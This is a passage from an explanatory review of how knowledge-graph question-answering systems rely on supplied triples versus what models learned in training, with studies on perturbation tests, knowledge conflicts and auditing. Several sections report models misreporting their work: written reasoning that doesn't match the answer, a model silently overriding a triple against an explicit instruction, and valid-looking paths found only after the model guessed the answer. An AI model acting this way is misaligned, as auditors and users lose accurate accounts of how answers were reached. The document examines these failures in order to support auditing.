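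Suppose the Paris graph has three triples: (Paris, capital of, France), (France, currency, euro) and (Paris, river, Seine). The system answers "euro" when it has both of the first two triples, which gives a similarity of 1. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", which gives a similarity of 0.2. Fitting the regression to all eight possible combinations of the triples gives coefficients of 0.4 for the capital, 0.4 for the currency and 0 for the river, with $\beta_0 = 0$.

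This ranking is correct, since the river triple had no influence. But the surrogate predicts a similarity of 0.4 when the graph contains only the capital triple, and the true value is 0.2. A linear model gives each triple separate credit, so it can't represent two triples that are useful only together. Multi-hop paths always have this structure. If the model already knew the answer and always replied "euro", all three coefficients would be 0, and the auditor could correctly conclude that the graph made no difference.

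KG-SMILE also weights the altered graphs when it fits the regression. Similar methods normally give more weight to the altered inputs that most resemble the original. The formula in the paper does the reverse, possibly because of a notation error.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-3.5-turbo on ten questions about diabetes, using triples from PrimeKGQA, a set of questions and facts based on PrimeKG. They marked which parts of the graph should matter for each question and measured how well the coefficients separated these from the rest. The average AUC was 0.878 when the model always chose its most probable next word, and 0.744 when its choices were more random. On two of the ten questions, the coefficients did no better than guessing, even at the less random setting.

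This comparison doesn't show whether the coefficients are faithful. The researchers marked the triples that an answer ought to depend on, while the method is meant to find those it did depend on. If the model had answered from its weights, an accurate method would highlight nothing and score badly. The paper's separate measure of "faithfulness" is the correlation between the AUC scores and the model's accuracy on outside benchmarks, which also doesn't test whether the answers depended on the triples. The text gives this correlation as 0.933 and 0.070 for the two settings, but a table gives 0.976 and 0.846.

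The regression fits its data almost perfectly, with errors so small that they are probably rounding errors. A fit that exact usually means that the regression has at least as many coefficients as observations, in which case it could fit random numbers too. A better check would be to remove new sets of triples and see whether the regression predicts how the answer changes. KG-SMILE makes sense for auditors because it doesn't depend on what a system cites, but its reliability remains largely unproven.

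### Why the results differ

The experiments agree most closely that models need the graph evidence to answer accurately. Accuracy fell sharply when Canedo removed the answer path, when Terrenzi and colleagues removed cited entities, and when *Reasoning on Graphs* supplied random paths. The main exception is the OpenBookQA results from Raman and colleagues. Those models received the graph through an encoder and only had to choose from a list of options, which they could often do from the text alone. Large language models that read triples as text seem to use them, at least on average and when they don't already know the answer.

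The results conflict on whether the cited evidence is sufficient. Canedo's models did just as well with the answer path alone, but two of the three agents lost most of their accuracy when they had only the entities they had cited. The most likely explanation is that Canedo put a path from a reference query directly into the prompt, while the agents had to search for their evidence again and had cited only about two entities. This could also explain why the surrounding triples made no difference to Canedo's models but may have helped the agents.

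An auditor should therefore ask how the system receives its evidence. If it retrieves a set of triples once and puts them in the prompt, a copy of the prompt records everything the model received from the graph. An agent's citations don't record everything it received, so the auditor needs a log of every entity and passage the agent opened.

All of these results are also averages. A hospital might learn that removing the cited evidence changes 70% of a system's answers without knowing whether a particular drug warning is among them. It can test that warning by running the question several times under each of three conditions: with the original graph, without the cited triples, and without a random set of other triples. Thirty runs would often be enough to show a clear difference, which is little work for a decision that matters.

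If the model still gives the warning after the hospital removes the evidence for it, however, the hospital can't tell whether the model found another route through the graph or remembered the fact from training. Changing the triple to a false value is more informative, because an answer that repeats the false value almost certainly came from the graph.

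## What models do when the graph contradicts what they learned in training

Changing a triple to a false value creates a knowledge conflict, in which the graph and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. Without a conflict, an auditor can't tell from the answer which of them the model used. If the auditor changes France's currency in the graph from the euro to the French franc, the model can answer "French franc" (adherence to the graph), "euro" (resistance), or something that matches neither source, such as "Swiss franc" or "I don't know".

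Another way to separate the two sources is to ask questions the model can't answer alone. Canedo separately analysed 48 questions on which the models had scored zero without a graph. A correct answer to such a question must depend on the supplied triples, but it doesn't show how the model handles a fact it already learned in training. That matters to anyone who edits a graph to correct a model, because the edited triple then conflicts with what the model learned.

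### Four degrees of alteration

A 2026 master's thesis tests this competition most directly. Dell’Oro, in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, took 1,462 questions from WebQSP, each with its own graph of about 4,000 triples, and made four altered versions of every graph. Each version replaced the correct answer wherever it occurred, so the altered graph did not contradict itself. The instructions for altering names use Benjamin Franklin as their example:

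| Alteration | Replacement for "Benjamin Franklin" |
|---|---|
| Slight | Thomas Washington |
| Significant | Yi Zhou |
| Comical | Benjamjam Franklerford |
| Unintelligible | A meaningless string of eight letters and digits |

Dell'Oro then ran graph-constrained reasoning and Reasoning on Graphs on all the versions. GPT-4.1-nano wrote the final answers for all 1,462 questions, and the larger GPT-4.1 did so for 86. The prompt favoured adherence by telling the model to answer "based solely on the reasoning paths" and warning that the answer might look incorrect or incomprehensible. Dell'Oro also tried Think-on-Graph but left it out of the main comparison because it found no path for 77% of the questions with nano and about half with GPT-4.1.

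These are the results for nano:

| Method and graph | Adherence | Resistance | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-constrained reasoning, original | 87% | – | 13% |
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| Unintelligible | 24% | 21% | 55% |
| Reasoning on Graphs, original | 80% | – | 20% |
| Slight | 50% | 21% | 30% |
| Significant | 39% | 20% | 41% |
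| Comical | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Unintelligible | 7% | 35% | 58% |

Even a slight change to the graph reduced the share of answers that followed it by 23 percentage points for graph-constrained reasoning and 30 for Reasoning on Graphs. In every altered version, less than half of the answers that didn't follow the graph matched what the model had learned in training. The rest matched neither source. Conflict between the two doesn't explain some of these failures, since 13% of answers for graph-constrained reasoning and 20% for Reasoning on Graphs were already wrong on the original graph.

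The larger model, GPT-4.1, was not clearly better. With slight alterations, its adherence was 60% for graph-constrained reasoning and 42% for Reasoning on Graphs, but with only 86 questions these figures could be off by about ten points. With unintelligible replacements, it did better than nano, at 41% for graph-constrained reasoning and 14% for Reasoning on Graphs. In the latter test, it gave the original answer to 57% of the questions, so a user would often have seen a path ending in a meaningless code next to a sensible answer that the path didn't contain.

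Surprisingly, comical names lowered adherence less than significant changes did, possibly because "Benjamjam Franklerford" still resembles the original name, while "Yi Zhou" does not. The altered data may also be flawed. The thesis prints the same instructions for altering places as for altering people, including a request for a first and last name. Unless this is a copying mistake in the appendix, many of the 500 questions about places had a person's name as the answer. A model that rejected such an answer would be reacting to a nonsensical graph, not simply preferring its memory.

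### Errors with the correct path in the prompt

Dell'Oro also checked whether each failure began before the final answer. A system failed at the path stage if none of its paths contained a shortest route from the question's entity to an answer. If it had such a path and still gave a different answer, it failed at the final stage. On the altered graphs, 75% to 86% of nano's errors occurred at the final stage.

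The alterations had some effect on the path stage. Reasoning on Graphs plans with relations alone, so changing the entities made no difference, and it found a correct path for 87% of questions in every version. Graph-constrained reasoning writes the entities too, and it found a correct path for 95% of questions on the original graph but 85% on the unintelligible one. Every path it wrote was still valid, but the small model chose correct paths less often when it didn't recognise the names, which can affect the evidence a user sees.

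The prompt can contain up to ten paths that lead to different places, so the right answer isn't obvious even when one of the paths is correct. With slight alterations and a correct path available, graph-constrained reasoning had 72% adherence on questions that nano could answer without a graph and 67% on questions it couldn't. For Reasoning on Graphs, the figures were 57% and 54%. If competition from memory were the main obstacle, adherence should have been higher on the questions that nano couldn't answer. Those questions may be harder, but the results suggest that many failures came from choosing badly among the paths.

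The split between known and unknown answers is also unreliable. Dell'Oro found that 44 of 100 answers the model gave without a graph, all marked wrong by the scoring, were valid. The benchmark's reference answers were incomplete, out of date or worded differently. For example, when asked what Jamaicans speak, the model answered "Patois (Jamaican Creole)", which the scoring marked wrong because the reference answer was "Jamaican Creole English Language". Only 29 of the 100 answers were plainly wrong. Nano's reported accuracy of 58% without a graph is therefore probably much too low, and it could answer many questions in the "unknown" group.

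### Prior bias and context bias

The thesis borrows two measures from a study of text passages. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, put 1,294 questions to six models, on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. The models answered each question alone, with a correct passage, and with passages in which the researchers had altered the answer. If $r(q)$ is the model's answer alone and $r(q \mid c)$ is its answer with passage $c$, the measures are

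$$\text{prior bias} = P\big(r(q \mid c)\ \text{wrong} \;\big|\; c\ \text{right},\ r(q)\ \text{wrong}\big)$$

$$\text{context bias} = P\big(r(q \mid c)\ \text{wrong} \;\big|\; c\ \text{wrong},\ r(q)\ \text{right}\big)$$

Prior bias is meant to capture cases where a model keeps its own mistake despite a correct source. Context bias is meant to capture cases where a model gives up a correct answer because the source gives a false one.

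Dell'Oro measures prior bias on the original graph and context bias on the altered ones, using only questions for which the system found a correct path. Dell'Oro also counts an answer towards context bias only if it matches the altered graph, so context bias is the same as adherence among questions the model could answer alone. With the unintelligible graphs excluded, context bias across both models ranged from 59% to 76% for graph-constrained reasoning and from 46% to 57% for Reasoning on Graphs.

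The thesis compares these figures with ClashEval's but attributes one of ClashEval's figures to the wrong model. It gives GPT-4o a context bias of 31.3% and concludes that Reasoning on Graphs falls between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. In ClashEval, 31.3% is the rate at which Claude Opus adopted the false passage. GPT-4o's rate was 60.8% and GPT-3.5's was 62.6%, so Reasoning on Graphs followed false evidence less often than either.

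The thesis also compares rates of prior bias that were counted differently. It reports 16% and 24% for nano with the two methods, and describes this as substantially higher than the 4.1% for GPT-4o. But the thesis counts every wrong answer, while the 4.1% covers only answers that repeated the model's own mistake. On the thesis's definition, GPT-4o's rate would be 9.7% and GPT-3.5's would be 15.9%. This difference in counting explains most of the apparent prior bias of graph systems, and faulty reference answers probably explain some of the rest.

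### Swapped answers and broken paths

GRACE, the benchmark behind the Paris example, tests conflict alongside other defects in the graph. Pham and colleagues made five versions of the graph for each of 4,028 questions about Wikidata. The question and its four answer options stay the same, but the right choice depends on the graph:

| Version | Change to the Paris graph | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
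| Clean | None | Euro |
| Broken | Removes the link from France to its currency | Insufficient information |
| Type matching | Adds the franc as a former currency | Euro |
| Topological | Adds heavily connected entities, such as Europe | Euro |
| Swapped | Replaces the euro with the franc | French franc |

Using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, a system that always retrieved from the graph chose correctly 60.9% of the time on clean graphs and 42.4% on swapped ones. RAPTOR, a retrieval system that organises text into a hierarchy of summaries, fell from 62.2% to 40.5%. These drops don't measure resistance exactly, because a model that misses the swapped answer may have chosen the real one, "insufficient information" or the fourth option. The test also shows the model the real answer as an option, which may make resistance more likely than in an open question.

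Pham and colleagues also tested filters that decide from the question alone whether to consult the graph. One filter avoided 68% of retrievals and lowered accuracy on clean graphs by only 1.4 points, but accuracy on swapped graphs fell by 9.7 points to 32.7%. The filter skips the graph when it predicts that the model can answer from memory, and those are the cases where an edited triple would have to override memory. A developer who tested the filter only on an unaltered graph would find it efficient and miss that it bypasses many corrections.

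The results on broken graphs show that relevant facts are not always enough to answer a question. Pham and colleagues trained a small network to score each triple's relevance to the question, and gave the scores to the language model along with the unchanged graph. This raised accuracy from 62.8% to 69.0% on clean graphs and by 7.6 points on swapped ones, but lowered it from 55.4% to 47.4% on broken ones. When the link to the euro is missing, (Paris, capital of, France) is still relevant to the question, and drawing attention to it seems to make the model more likely to answer anyway.

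They then added a separate estimate of whether the whole graph supports an answer, and had the system decline to answer when the estimate was too low. Accuracy on broken graphs rose to 67.9%. But the system also declined some questions it could have answered, and accuracy on the type-matching graphs fell slightly below its starting level.

The improvement on broken graphs is less convincing than it looks because about 99% of these graphs contain the phrase "Unknown entity", as Pham and colleagues acknowledge. The network may have learned to spot those words instead of recognising a missing step. This cue doesn't affect the results on swapped graphs.

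Another limitation is that the conflicts are artificial. *TruthfulRAG* (2025), which presents a method for resolving conflicts, attributes them to external sources changing while the model's knowledge stays fixed. If so, many real conflicts should involve recently changed facts. Only 4.7% of GRACE's questions ask about a current status, while 51.3% ask about timeless facts, on which a well-kept graph and a good model would seldom disagree.

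### Combining an altered fact with remembered ones

When a graph holds only part of the answer, the model has to combine the supplied triples with facts it learned in training. An altered triple makes this harder, because the model must disregard one learned fact and keep using the others. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to disregard the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

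They first asked commercial models yes-or-no questions about causes. When the prompt repeated something the models already knew, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right at least 90% of the time. When it contradicted their knowledge, accuracy was close to 50%, about what guessing would give. In one example, they told the model that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether such rain promotes cactus growth. The expected answer to a question like this is debatable, so some errors may reflect unclear questions.

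Yamin and colleagues suspected that commercial models favour memory partly because developers train them to be factual. To remove this influence, they trained small models from scratch on a randomly generated knowledge graph. The models learned every triple and could combine two of them to answer new questions. The researchers then trained them further on questions whose prompts changed one triple. The change affected the first hop in some questions, affected the second hop in others, and was irrelevant to the rest.

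The models soon learned to repeat whichever entity the altered triple introduced. This gave the right answer when the change affected the second hop, because the new entity was then the answer. It gave the wrong answer when the change was irrelevant, and the models never became good at those questions. They learned to answer all three types of question when the original training included altered triples.

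The graph in this experiment is stored in the model's weights and the prompt supplies only one triple, unlike in a system that retrieves its evidence. The experiment is most relevant to systems that fill gaps from memory, as Think-on-Graph did with Anthony Albanese's party. It also exposes a weakness in simple conflict tests, because a model that copies any unusual entity from the prompt would answer "French franc" after the auditor's change and appear to be following the path. The auditor should therefore also change something irrelevant, such as the river in (Paris, river, Seine), and check that the answer stays the same.

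Newer models often reach the altered answer without reporting the steps correctly. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that require a table, a text passage and a knowledge graph, each containing one false entity. The false entities form a chain, which a model that relies on memory should fail to follow. The researchers separately scored the final answer and how well the entities in the model's written reasoning matched the chain.

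| Model | Answer accuracy | Reasoning-chain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.0% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 52.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 78.8% | 34.7% |

All 14 models in the study scored lower on the reasoning chain than on the final answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, once named a wrong intermediate entity and still answered correctly. Some of the gap may come from models leaving a step out of their written reasoning. The order of the sources also affected the scores. GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning-chain accuracy ranged from 27.9% to 38.5% depending on whether the table, text or graph came first. Adherence shows that an answer depends on the altered evidence, but the model's account of how it reached that answer may still be wrong.

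### When the model misreads a triple

A model can also give the wrong answer because it misunderstands a triple, even when the triple doesn't conflict with what it learned in training. Suppose a graph contains (France, language, Breton), which is true because some people in France speak Breton. If the model reads "language" as "official language", it will wrongly conclude that Breton is an official language of France. Deleting the triple would change the answer, so the system would also pass a test of whether it relies on the graph.

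Researchers have found this kind of error in models that turn triples into sentences. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) reports outputs that changed "language" to "official language", "club" to "plays for" and "largest city" to "county seat". One of its authors checked 110 outputs from each of two models and found that 12 of the 220 added unsupported meaning. Nine of the 12 came from Nemotron-3-Ultra, the newer model. The language models used as judges caught only one of the 12, so automatic checks probably miss most such errors.

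In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models put sets of triples about Czech and Slovak subjects into words. Some triples were true, some were false and some involved fictional entities. A language model, Kimi K3, judged the outputs. For models with over 100 billion parameters, it flagged a reversed relation in less than 1% of outputs and a wrong relation in about 1%. For the smallest models, the rates were about 3% for reversed relations and 4% to 6% for wrong ones. The true rates may be higher, since judges can miss subtle rewording.

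The models put false triples into words almost as accurately as true ones, scoring on average only 0.05 lower on a scale from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the gap was three to four times as large, but DeepSeek agreed less well with human ratings. The small gap is evidence that models can usually repeat a statement that contradicts their knowledge. However, many of the facts were obscure, and even the best model was right only 54% of the time when asked to sort the triples into true, false and fictional. Many of the false triples therefore probably didn't contradict anything the models knew. Restating a triple is also easier than using it to answer a question, because restating doesn't prompt the model to recall its own answer.

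In some clear cases, a model still did not follow the graph. One false triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620, despite an instruction in the prompt to preserve every value exactly. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not been born yet.

### Whether resistance is a fault

Llama corrected the battle's date, which would please most readers but broke the instruction. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy or following the instruction matters more. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset for training models to follow supplied evidence, treats resisting that evidence as a failure. Wu and colleagues worry more about models that repeat false information and want a model to judge which source is right in each case.

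They found that some models can do this to a degree. When the passage was right and the model's answer without it was wrong, Claude Opus and GPT-4o both followed the passage about 90% of the time. Opus was better at rejecting false passages. When the passage was wrong and the model's answer without it was right, Opus repeated the false answer in 31.3% of cases, compared with 60.8% for GPT-4o. Models in general were less likely to adopt a value from the passage when it was further from the truth or when they were more confident in their own answer.

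Whether such judgement improves accuracy depends on how often the source is right when the two disagree. Let $p$ be the share of conflicts in which the graph is right, and assume that the model is right in all the others. A system that always follows the graph is correct in a share $p$ of conflicts. A system that behaves like Opus follows a correct source 90.1% of the time and keeps its own correct answer 58.5% of the time, so its accuracy is

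$$0.901\,p + 0.585\,(1 - p)$$

The two are equally accurate when $p$ is about 0.86. Above that, always following the graph is more accurate. ClashEval used text passages and models from 2024, so the exact threshold won't apply to a current graph system, but the same reasoning will.

A very accurate graph can still fall below this threshold. Suppose 99% of its triples are correct and the model alone gets 80% of the facts right. If their errors are independent, the graph is right in about 96% of the conflicts where one of them is right. If the model gets 98% of the facts right, that figure falls to about 67%, and judgement like Opus's would do better. So the case for letting the graph decide is strongest for obscure facts, such as those about rare diseases, and weakest for common knowledge.

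A model that rejects a false passage can also fall back on an error of its own. In one of ClashEval's examples, the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the passage. It repeated the passage's figure when that was 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. Rejecting 300 mg was sensible, but 20 mg was still wrong, and a pharmacist would have had no source for it.

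If a model silently corrects a wrong triple, the user gets a good answer, but the path shown to an auditor doesn't support it, and nobody learns that the graph needs repair. A database running a formal query can't override the graph this way, but it will return matching triples whether they are true or false.

These disagreements are easier to audit when the model reports them. Llama objected to the album date and gave a reason that anyone could check, but it changed the battle's date without indicating that the graph gave a different one. A system could keep the graph's answer and show the model's objection beside it as a warning, so that an editor could check the triple.

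## Knowledge that influences answers but appears in no supplied graph

When a model overrides a false triple, its answer conflicts with the graph, and anyone who compares the two can see it. Usually, though, the model reaches its answer using correct facts from its training, so there is no conflict to notice, and the displayed path doesn't show that the model used those facts.

Some developers claim to have stopped models from drawing on knowledge outside the graph. *Reliability and grounding*, a documentation page for the graph database software FalkorDB, states that answers come "never from the model's parametric memory". The software has other safeguards, but it relies partly on a prompt instruction to use only the supplied context and to admit when that context is insufficient.

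Telling a model to use only the supplied facts does have an effect. Canedo's models generally declined to answer when they were given this instruction and no relevant facts. But Dell'Oro's prompt contained a similar instruction, and when the graphs were altered, GPT-4.1-nano still answered between 10% and 35% of questions with what it had learned in training. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that a model follows the instruction better when the prompt contains nothing useful than when it contains evidence the model can add to or override.

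### Where parametric knowledge enters

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Paths-over-Graph*, describe a system that consults the model at almost every stage, which makes it a good example. It would handle the Paris question roughly like this:

1. The model picks out "Paris", and software matches it to the most similar name in the graph. The model then writes a short plan that links Paris to a country and the country to the answer.
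2. Software collects paths from Paris and keeps up to 80 whose text best matches the plan. The model chooses three.
3. The model cuts those paths down to the triples it considers relevant.
4. The model judges whether the triples answer the question. If they do, it writes the answer.
5. If they don't, the software searches further from Paris. If that fails too, the model predicts an answer, partly from its own knowledge, and the software looks for paths that include it. A last search adds neighbouring entities.
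6. If every search fails, the model answers from the paths and its own knowledge together.

Only the last two steps explicitly require parametric knowledge, but the model needs it in the others too. To write the plan, it has to understand that "Paris" means a city and that countries have currencies. Much of this is ordinary knowledge of language, which auditors don't need to see recorded in triples. The reasoning becomes hard to audit when the answer depends on a factual claim that nobody can see.

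A model can easily draw on knowledge from outside the graph when it chooses between paths. Suppose the graph contains both (France, currency, euro) and (France, currency, CFP franc). Only France's Pacific territories use the CFP franc. A model that learned this in training would drop the second path for a good reason that appears in no triple.

Parametric knowledge can also affect when a model stops searching. If the graph is missing the link between France and the euro, a model already likely to answer "euro" may stop at (Paris, capital of, France) as if it were enough evidence. The results on GRACE's broken graphs fit this explanation, since drawing attention to relevant triples seemed to make the model more likely to answer when a step was missing.

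Finally, facts can enter through the wording of an answer. *OntoKG-EQ* warns that even connecting phrases can introduce claims about cause, comparison or time that the evidence doesn't support. Given only (France, currency, euro), a model might write that France has used euro notes and coins since 2002, a correct date that it learned in training.

Think-on-Graph has the model answer from its parametric knowledge when the graph search reaches its depth limit. In Dell'Oro's trial with GPT-4.1-nano, Think-on-Graph found no path for 77% of questions, so most of the answers a user saw would probably have come from the model's parametric knowledge.

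### One attempt to count the sources of answers

Tan and colleagues tried to measure how much their system relies on the graph and how much on the model's own knowledge. They sorted its correct answers on three benchmarks into three groups. In the largest group, the answer came from graph paths alone. In up to 14% of cases, the paths did not reach the answer and the model supplied the rest. In up to 9%, the model predicted an answer and the system then used the graph to verify it. Tan and colleagues conclude that the system relies mainly on the graph.

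An auditor can tell when the model filled a gap, because the path doesn't reach the answer. It is harder to tell when the model predicted the answer first, because the user sees a complete and valid path even though the system found it by searching for the model's guess. Wallat and colleagues consider this order of work unfaithful by design. The path may still be good evidence for the answer, so a user who only wants to know whether the answer is right loses little. Someone investigating the system would need the log to record that the guess came first.

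These percentages probably understate the influence of parametric knowledge. An answer can count as coming from the graph alone when a path leads to it, even if the model would have given the same answer without a path. The scores in the same paper give some idea of how often that could happen.

### How many correct answers needed the graph

Suppose a model answers a share $A$ of questions correctly without a graph and a share $B$ of the same questions correctly with one. The share it answers correctly both times must lie within these limits:

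$$\max(0,\ A + B - 1)\ \le\ \text{correct both times}\ \le\ \min(A, B)$$

In Dell'Oro's tests, GPT-4.1-nano answered 58% of the WebQSP questions correctly without a graph and 87% with graph-constrained reasoning. Out of every 100 questions, then, between 45 and 58 were answered correctly both with and without the graph. The lower figure assumes that the graph system got all 42 of the questions nano had missed right, and the higher figure assumes that it got all 58 of the questions nano had answered correctly right again. So 52% to 67% of the graph system's correct answers were to questions the model could already answer, and for these there is no evidence that the model needed the path.

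The model may still have read some of those answers from the path, but their being correct is no evidence that it did.

The true share is probably higher, because 44 of the 100 supposed errors that Dell'Oro checked were valid answers. If that rate holds for all of nano's supposed errors, nano could answer about 76 of every 100 questions alone. At least 63 of the graph system's correct answers would then be to questions nano could answer alone.

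The same calculation for Paths-over-Graph with GPT-3.5-Turbo gives results that vary widely between benchmarks. Tan and colleagues took the scores without a graph from the Think-on-Graph paper, so the scores with and without a graph may come from different versions of the model.

| Benchmark | Correct without a graph | Correct with Paths-over-Graph | Share of correct answers on questions the model could already answer |
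|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 63.3% | 93.9% | 61–67% |
| GrailQA | 29.4% | 91.6% | 23–32% |
| Simple Questions | 20.0% | 80.8% | 1–25% |

The table leaves out CWQ because the calculation is valid only if both papers used the same questions, and they don't appear to have done so for CWQ.

On GrailQA, at least two thirds of the correct answers are to questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo got wrong without the graph, which is good evidence that the graph system contributed something. Most of the correct answers on WebQSP don't provide this evidence. GrailQA is therefore the better benchmark for showing that a system depends on its graph, at least with this model. Newer models can probably answer more GrailQA questions from memory.

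Developers can run each question through their own systems with and without the graph and count the overlap exactly, so they don't need these limits. Readers have to estimate the overlap because papers usually publish only the two averages.

### Familiar facts and invented ones

A clinical study gives clearer evidence because it compares facts that models probably learned in training with facts that they can't have learned. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested four OpenAI models on questions from MedQA, a benchmark modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered alone, then with triples that a simple search had found in PrimeKG, and then with the results of Cypher queries that GPT-4.1 had written. Both researchers work for the company that makes the graph database they tested, although many of their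 findings are unfavourable to graphs.

They also built a graph of fictional drugs and diseases and wrote multiple-choice questions about it. The table shows accuracy with each model working alone and with the query results:

| Model | MedQA, alone | MedQA, with PrimeKG | Invented facts, alone | Invented facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
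| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

Neither way of using PrimeKG changed a MedQA score by more than 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Across two full runs, the largest change was 5.5 points. In an early trial with eight questions, the graph appeared to raise one model's score by 25 points and lower another's by 12.5, but this pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

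Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that PrimeKG made no difference because the models had already learned its facts. That is probably part of the explanation, but the graph may also have often lacked the fact that decided the question. They report that 82% of the queries returned something, and they give one example of a relevant result, a list of first-line antibiotics for a patient with diphtheria. But they don't report how often the results contained enough to answer the question.

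GPT-5.2 was right about 92% of the time both with and without PrimeKG, so these scores can't show that its answers depended on the graph. At least 92% of its correct answers with the graph were to questions it also answered correctly without it. A hospital that saw only the 92% score and a set of relevant triples might easily credit the graph.

The invented facts produced a much clearer result. Without the graph, all four models scored slightly below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With the graph, they were almost always right. The models can't have learned facts about fictional drugs in training, so these answers must have depended on the graph. But the questions were easy for a graph system, because each took a simple lookup in a graph built to answer it.

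Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also put both kinds of fact into one graph, with 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones. Every model got all the textbook questions right with or without the graph, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers had picked facts that models reliably know. Accuracy on the invented facts was between 22.5% and 32.5% without the graph and 100% with it. A program with no language model, which ran a prewritten query and matched the result to an answer option, also scored 100% on both kinds of fact. The study supports the position that the database should determine the answer for simple lookups like these.

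In another experiment, the models answered questions about invented facts equally well whether they were given a graph or the source passage as plain text in the prompt. The graph added a record of where each fact came from and required fewer calls to the model.

### Why a new fact may not be unknown

The clinical study suggests that a model's reliance on the graph is easiest to show for private or very recent facts. If a hospital's formulary lists a locally agreed dose limit and the system reports it correctly, the model can't have remembered it from a textbook.

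A language model may answer correctly about a fact that is newer than its training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs that the US regulator approved in 2026, after most of the models they tested had been trained. Without a graph, the models picked the right drug for a condition about 84% of the time. Drug names follow international conventions, and an ending such as "-penem" marks a family of antibiotics, so a model can match the drug to an infection without knowing anything about its approval. Only pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, had a name without such a clue, and the models identified it once in 12 attempts.

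An auditor should ask the question without the graph before treating a correct answer as evidence that the system relied on the graph. The auditor could also add fictional drugs with random names to a test copy of the graph. Correct answers about them would show that the system can read and use the graph, but not that it follows the graph on familiar drugs, where what the model learned in training competes with the supplied triples.

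### Checking claims from memory

Graphs can also improve accuracy on public facts. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, tested two models on 300 claims from FactKG, a collection of true and false claims based on the public graph DBpedia. The models judged each claim first on its own, then with all the triples one hop from the entities it mentions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 71.67% to 84.33%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 74.67% to 84.00%.

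This is a larger gain than PrimeKG gave on MedQA, possibly because the claims were more obscure than the medical facts or because the triples matched the claims more closely. The graph may not account for the whole gain, because when the models had the triples, they also had to reason step by step and cite the ones they used.

The paper labels the first condition "memorization", but the score includes some luck. There are only two possible answers, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy will be

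$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)$$

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy of 71.67% would then mean that it knew about 43% of the answers, and GPT-4.1-mini's 74.67% that it knew about 49%. Even these figures may be too high. Upadhyay and colleagues point out that models can do well on FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset, without consulting any evidence, because of how the claims are worded. If FactKG has the same weakness, some correct answers came from the wording of the claims rather than from memory or luck.

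Scores that measure wording can also stay the same when the graph is removed. *OntoKG-EQ* cites a 2026 conference paper by Ahmad and Khan, *Evaluating GraphRAG for traceable and interpretable question answering*, which found that a system without graph retrieval kept its lexical accuracy but lost all its traceable evidence. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE calculate lexical accuracy as the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference answer. Ahmad and Khan also found that these metrics correlate only weakly with how well an answer is grounded in the graph's structure.

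*OntoKG-EQ* repeats the finding without figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The loss of evidence is unsurprising, since a system that retrieves no triples has none to show. The stable scores are more interesting, but measures of word overlap can score a wrong answer highly. For example, "France uses the euro" and "France uses the franc" share three of their four words. A developer who monitors only these scores might not notice that graph retrieval had stopped working.

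### When a triple works as a reminder

An answer can also draw on the supplied graph and the model's memory together, when a triple from the graph prompts the model to recall a fact it would otherwise miss. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAKE, a system that uses this effect.

In one experiment, a model received a question and up to ten related triples, after every triple containing the answer had been removed. The model then wrote extra triples, and a second model with fixed weights answered from the combined set. During training, the first model was rewarded when the second answered correctly. For example, the supplied graph might contain only (Paris, capital of, France), and the first model might add (France, currency, euro).

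If $M_0$ is the answering model, $c$ the supplied triples, $\mathcal{I}$ the added ones and $a^*$ the correct answer, the method succeeds when

$$M_0(q, c) \neq a^* \quad\text{and}\quad M_0(q, c \cup \mathcal{I}) = a^*$$

Average accuracy on three multi-hop benchmarks rose from 24.4% to 31.3% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 26.4% to 33.2% with a newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ying and colleagues also used a language model to evaluate the added triples. It classified over 80% as providing factual links that the supplied graph didn't contain or imply, and more than half as expressing knowledge the model couldn't produce when asked directly.

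Knowledge stored in a model's weights complicates perturbation tests. Suppose a system displays only the triple (Paris, capital of, France) and answers "euro" to a question about currency. If the answer changes when an auditor deletes the triple, the answer relied on it. But the triple doesn't establish what currency France uses, and may only have led the model to use a fact from its weights. The auditor therefore also has to check whether the triple supports the answer.

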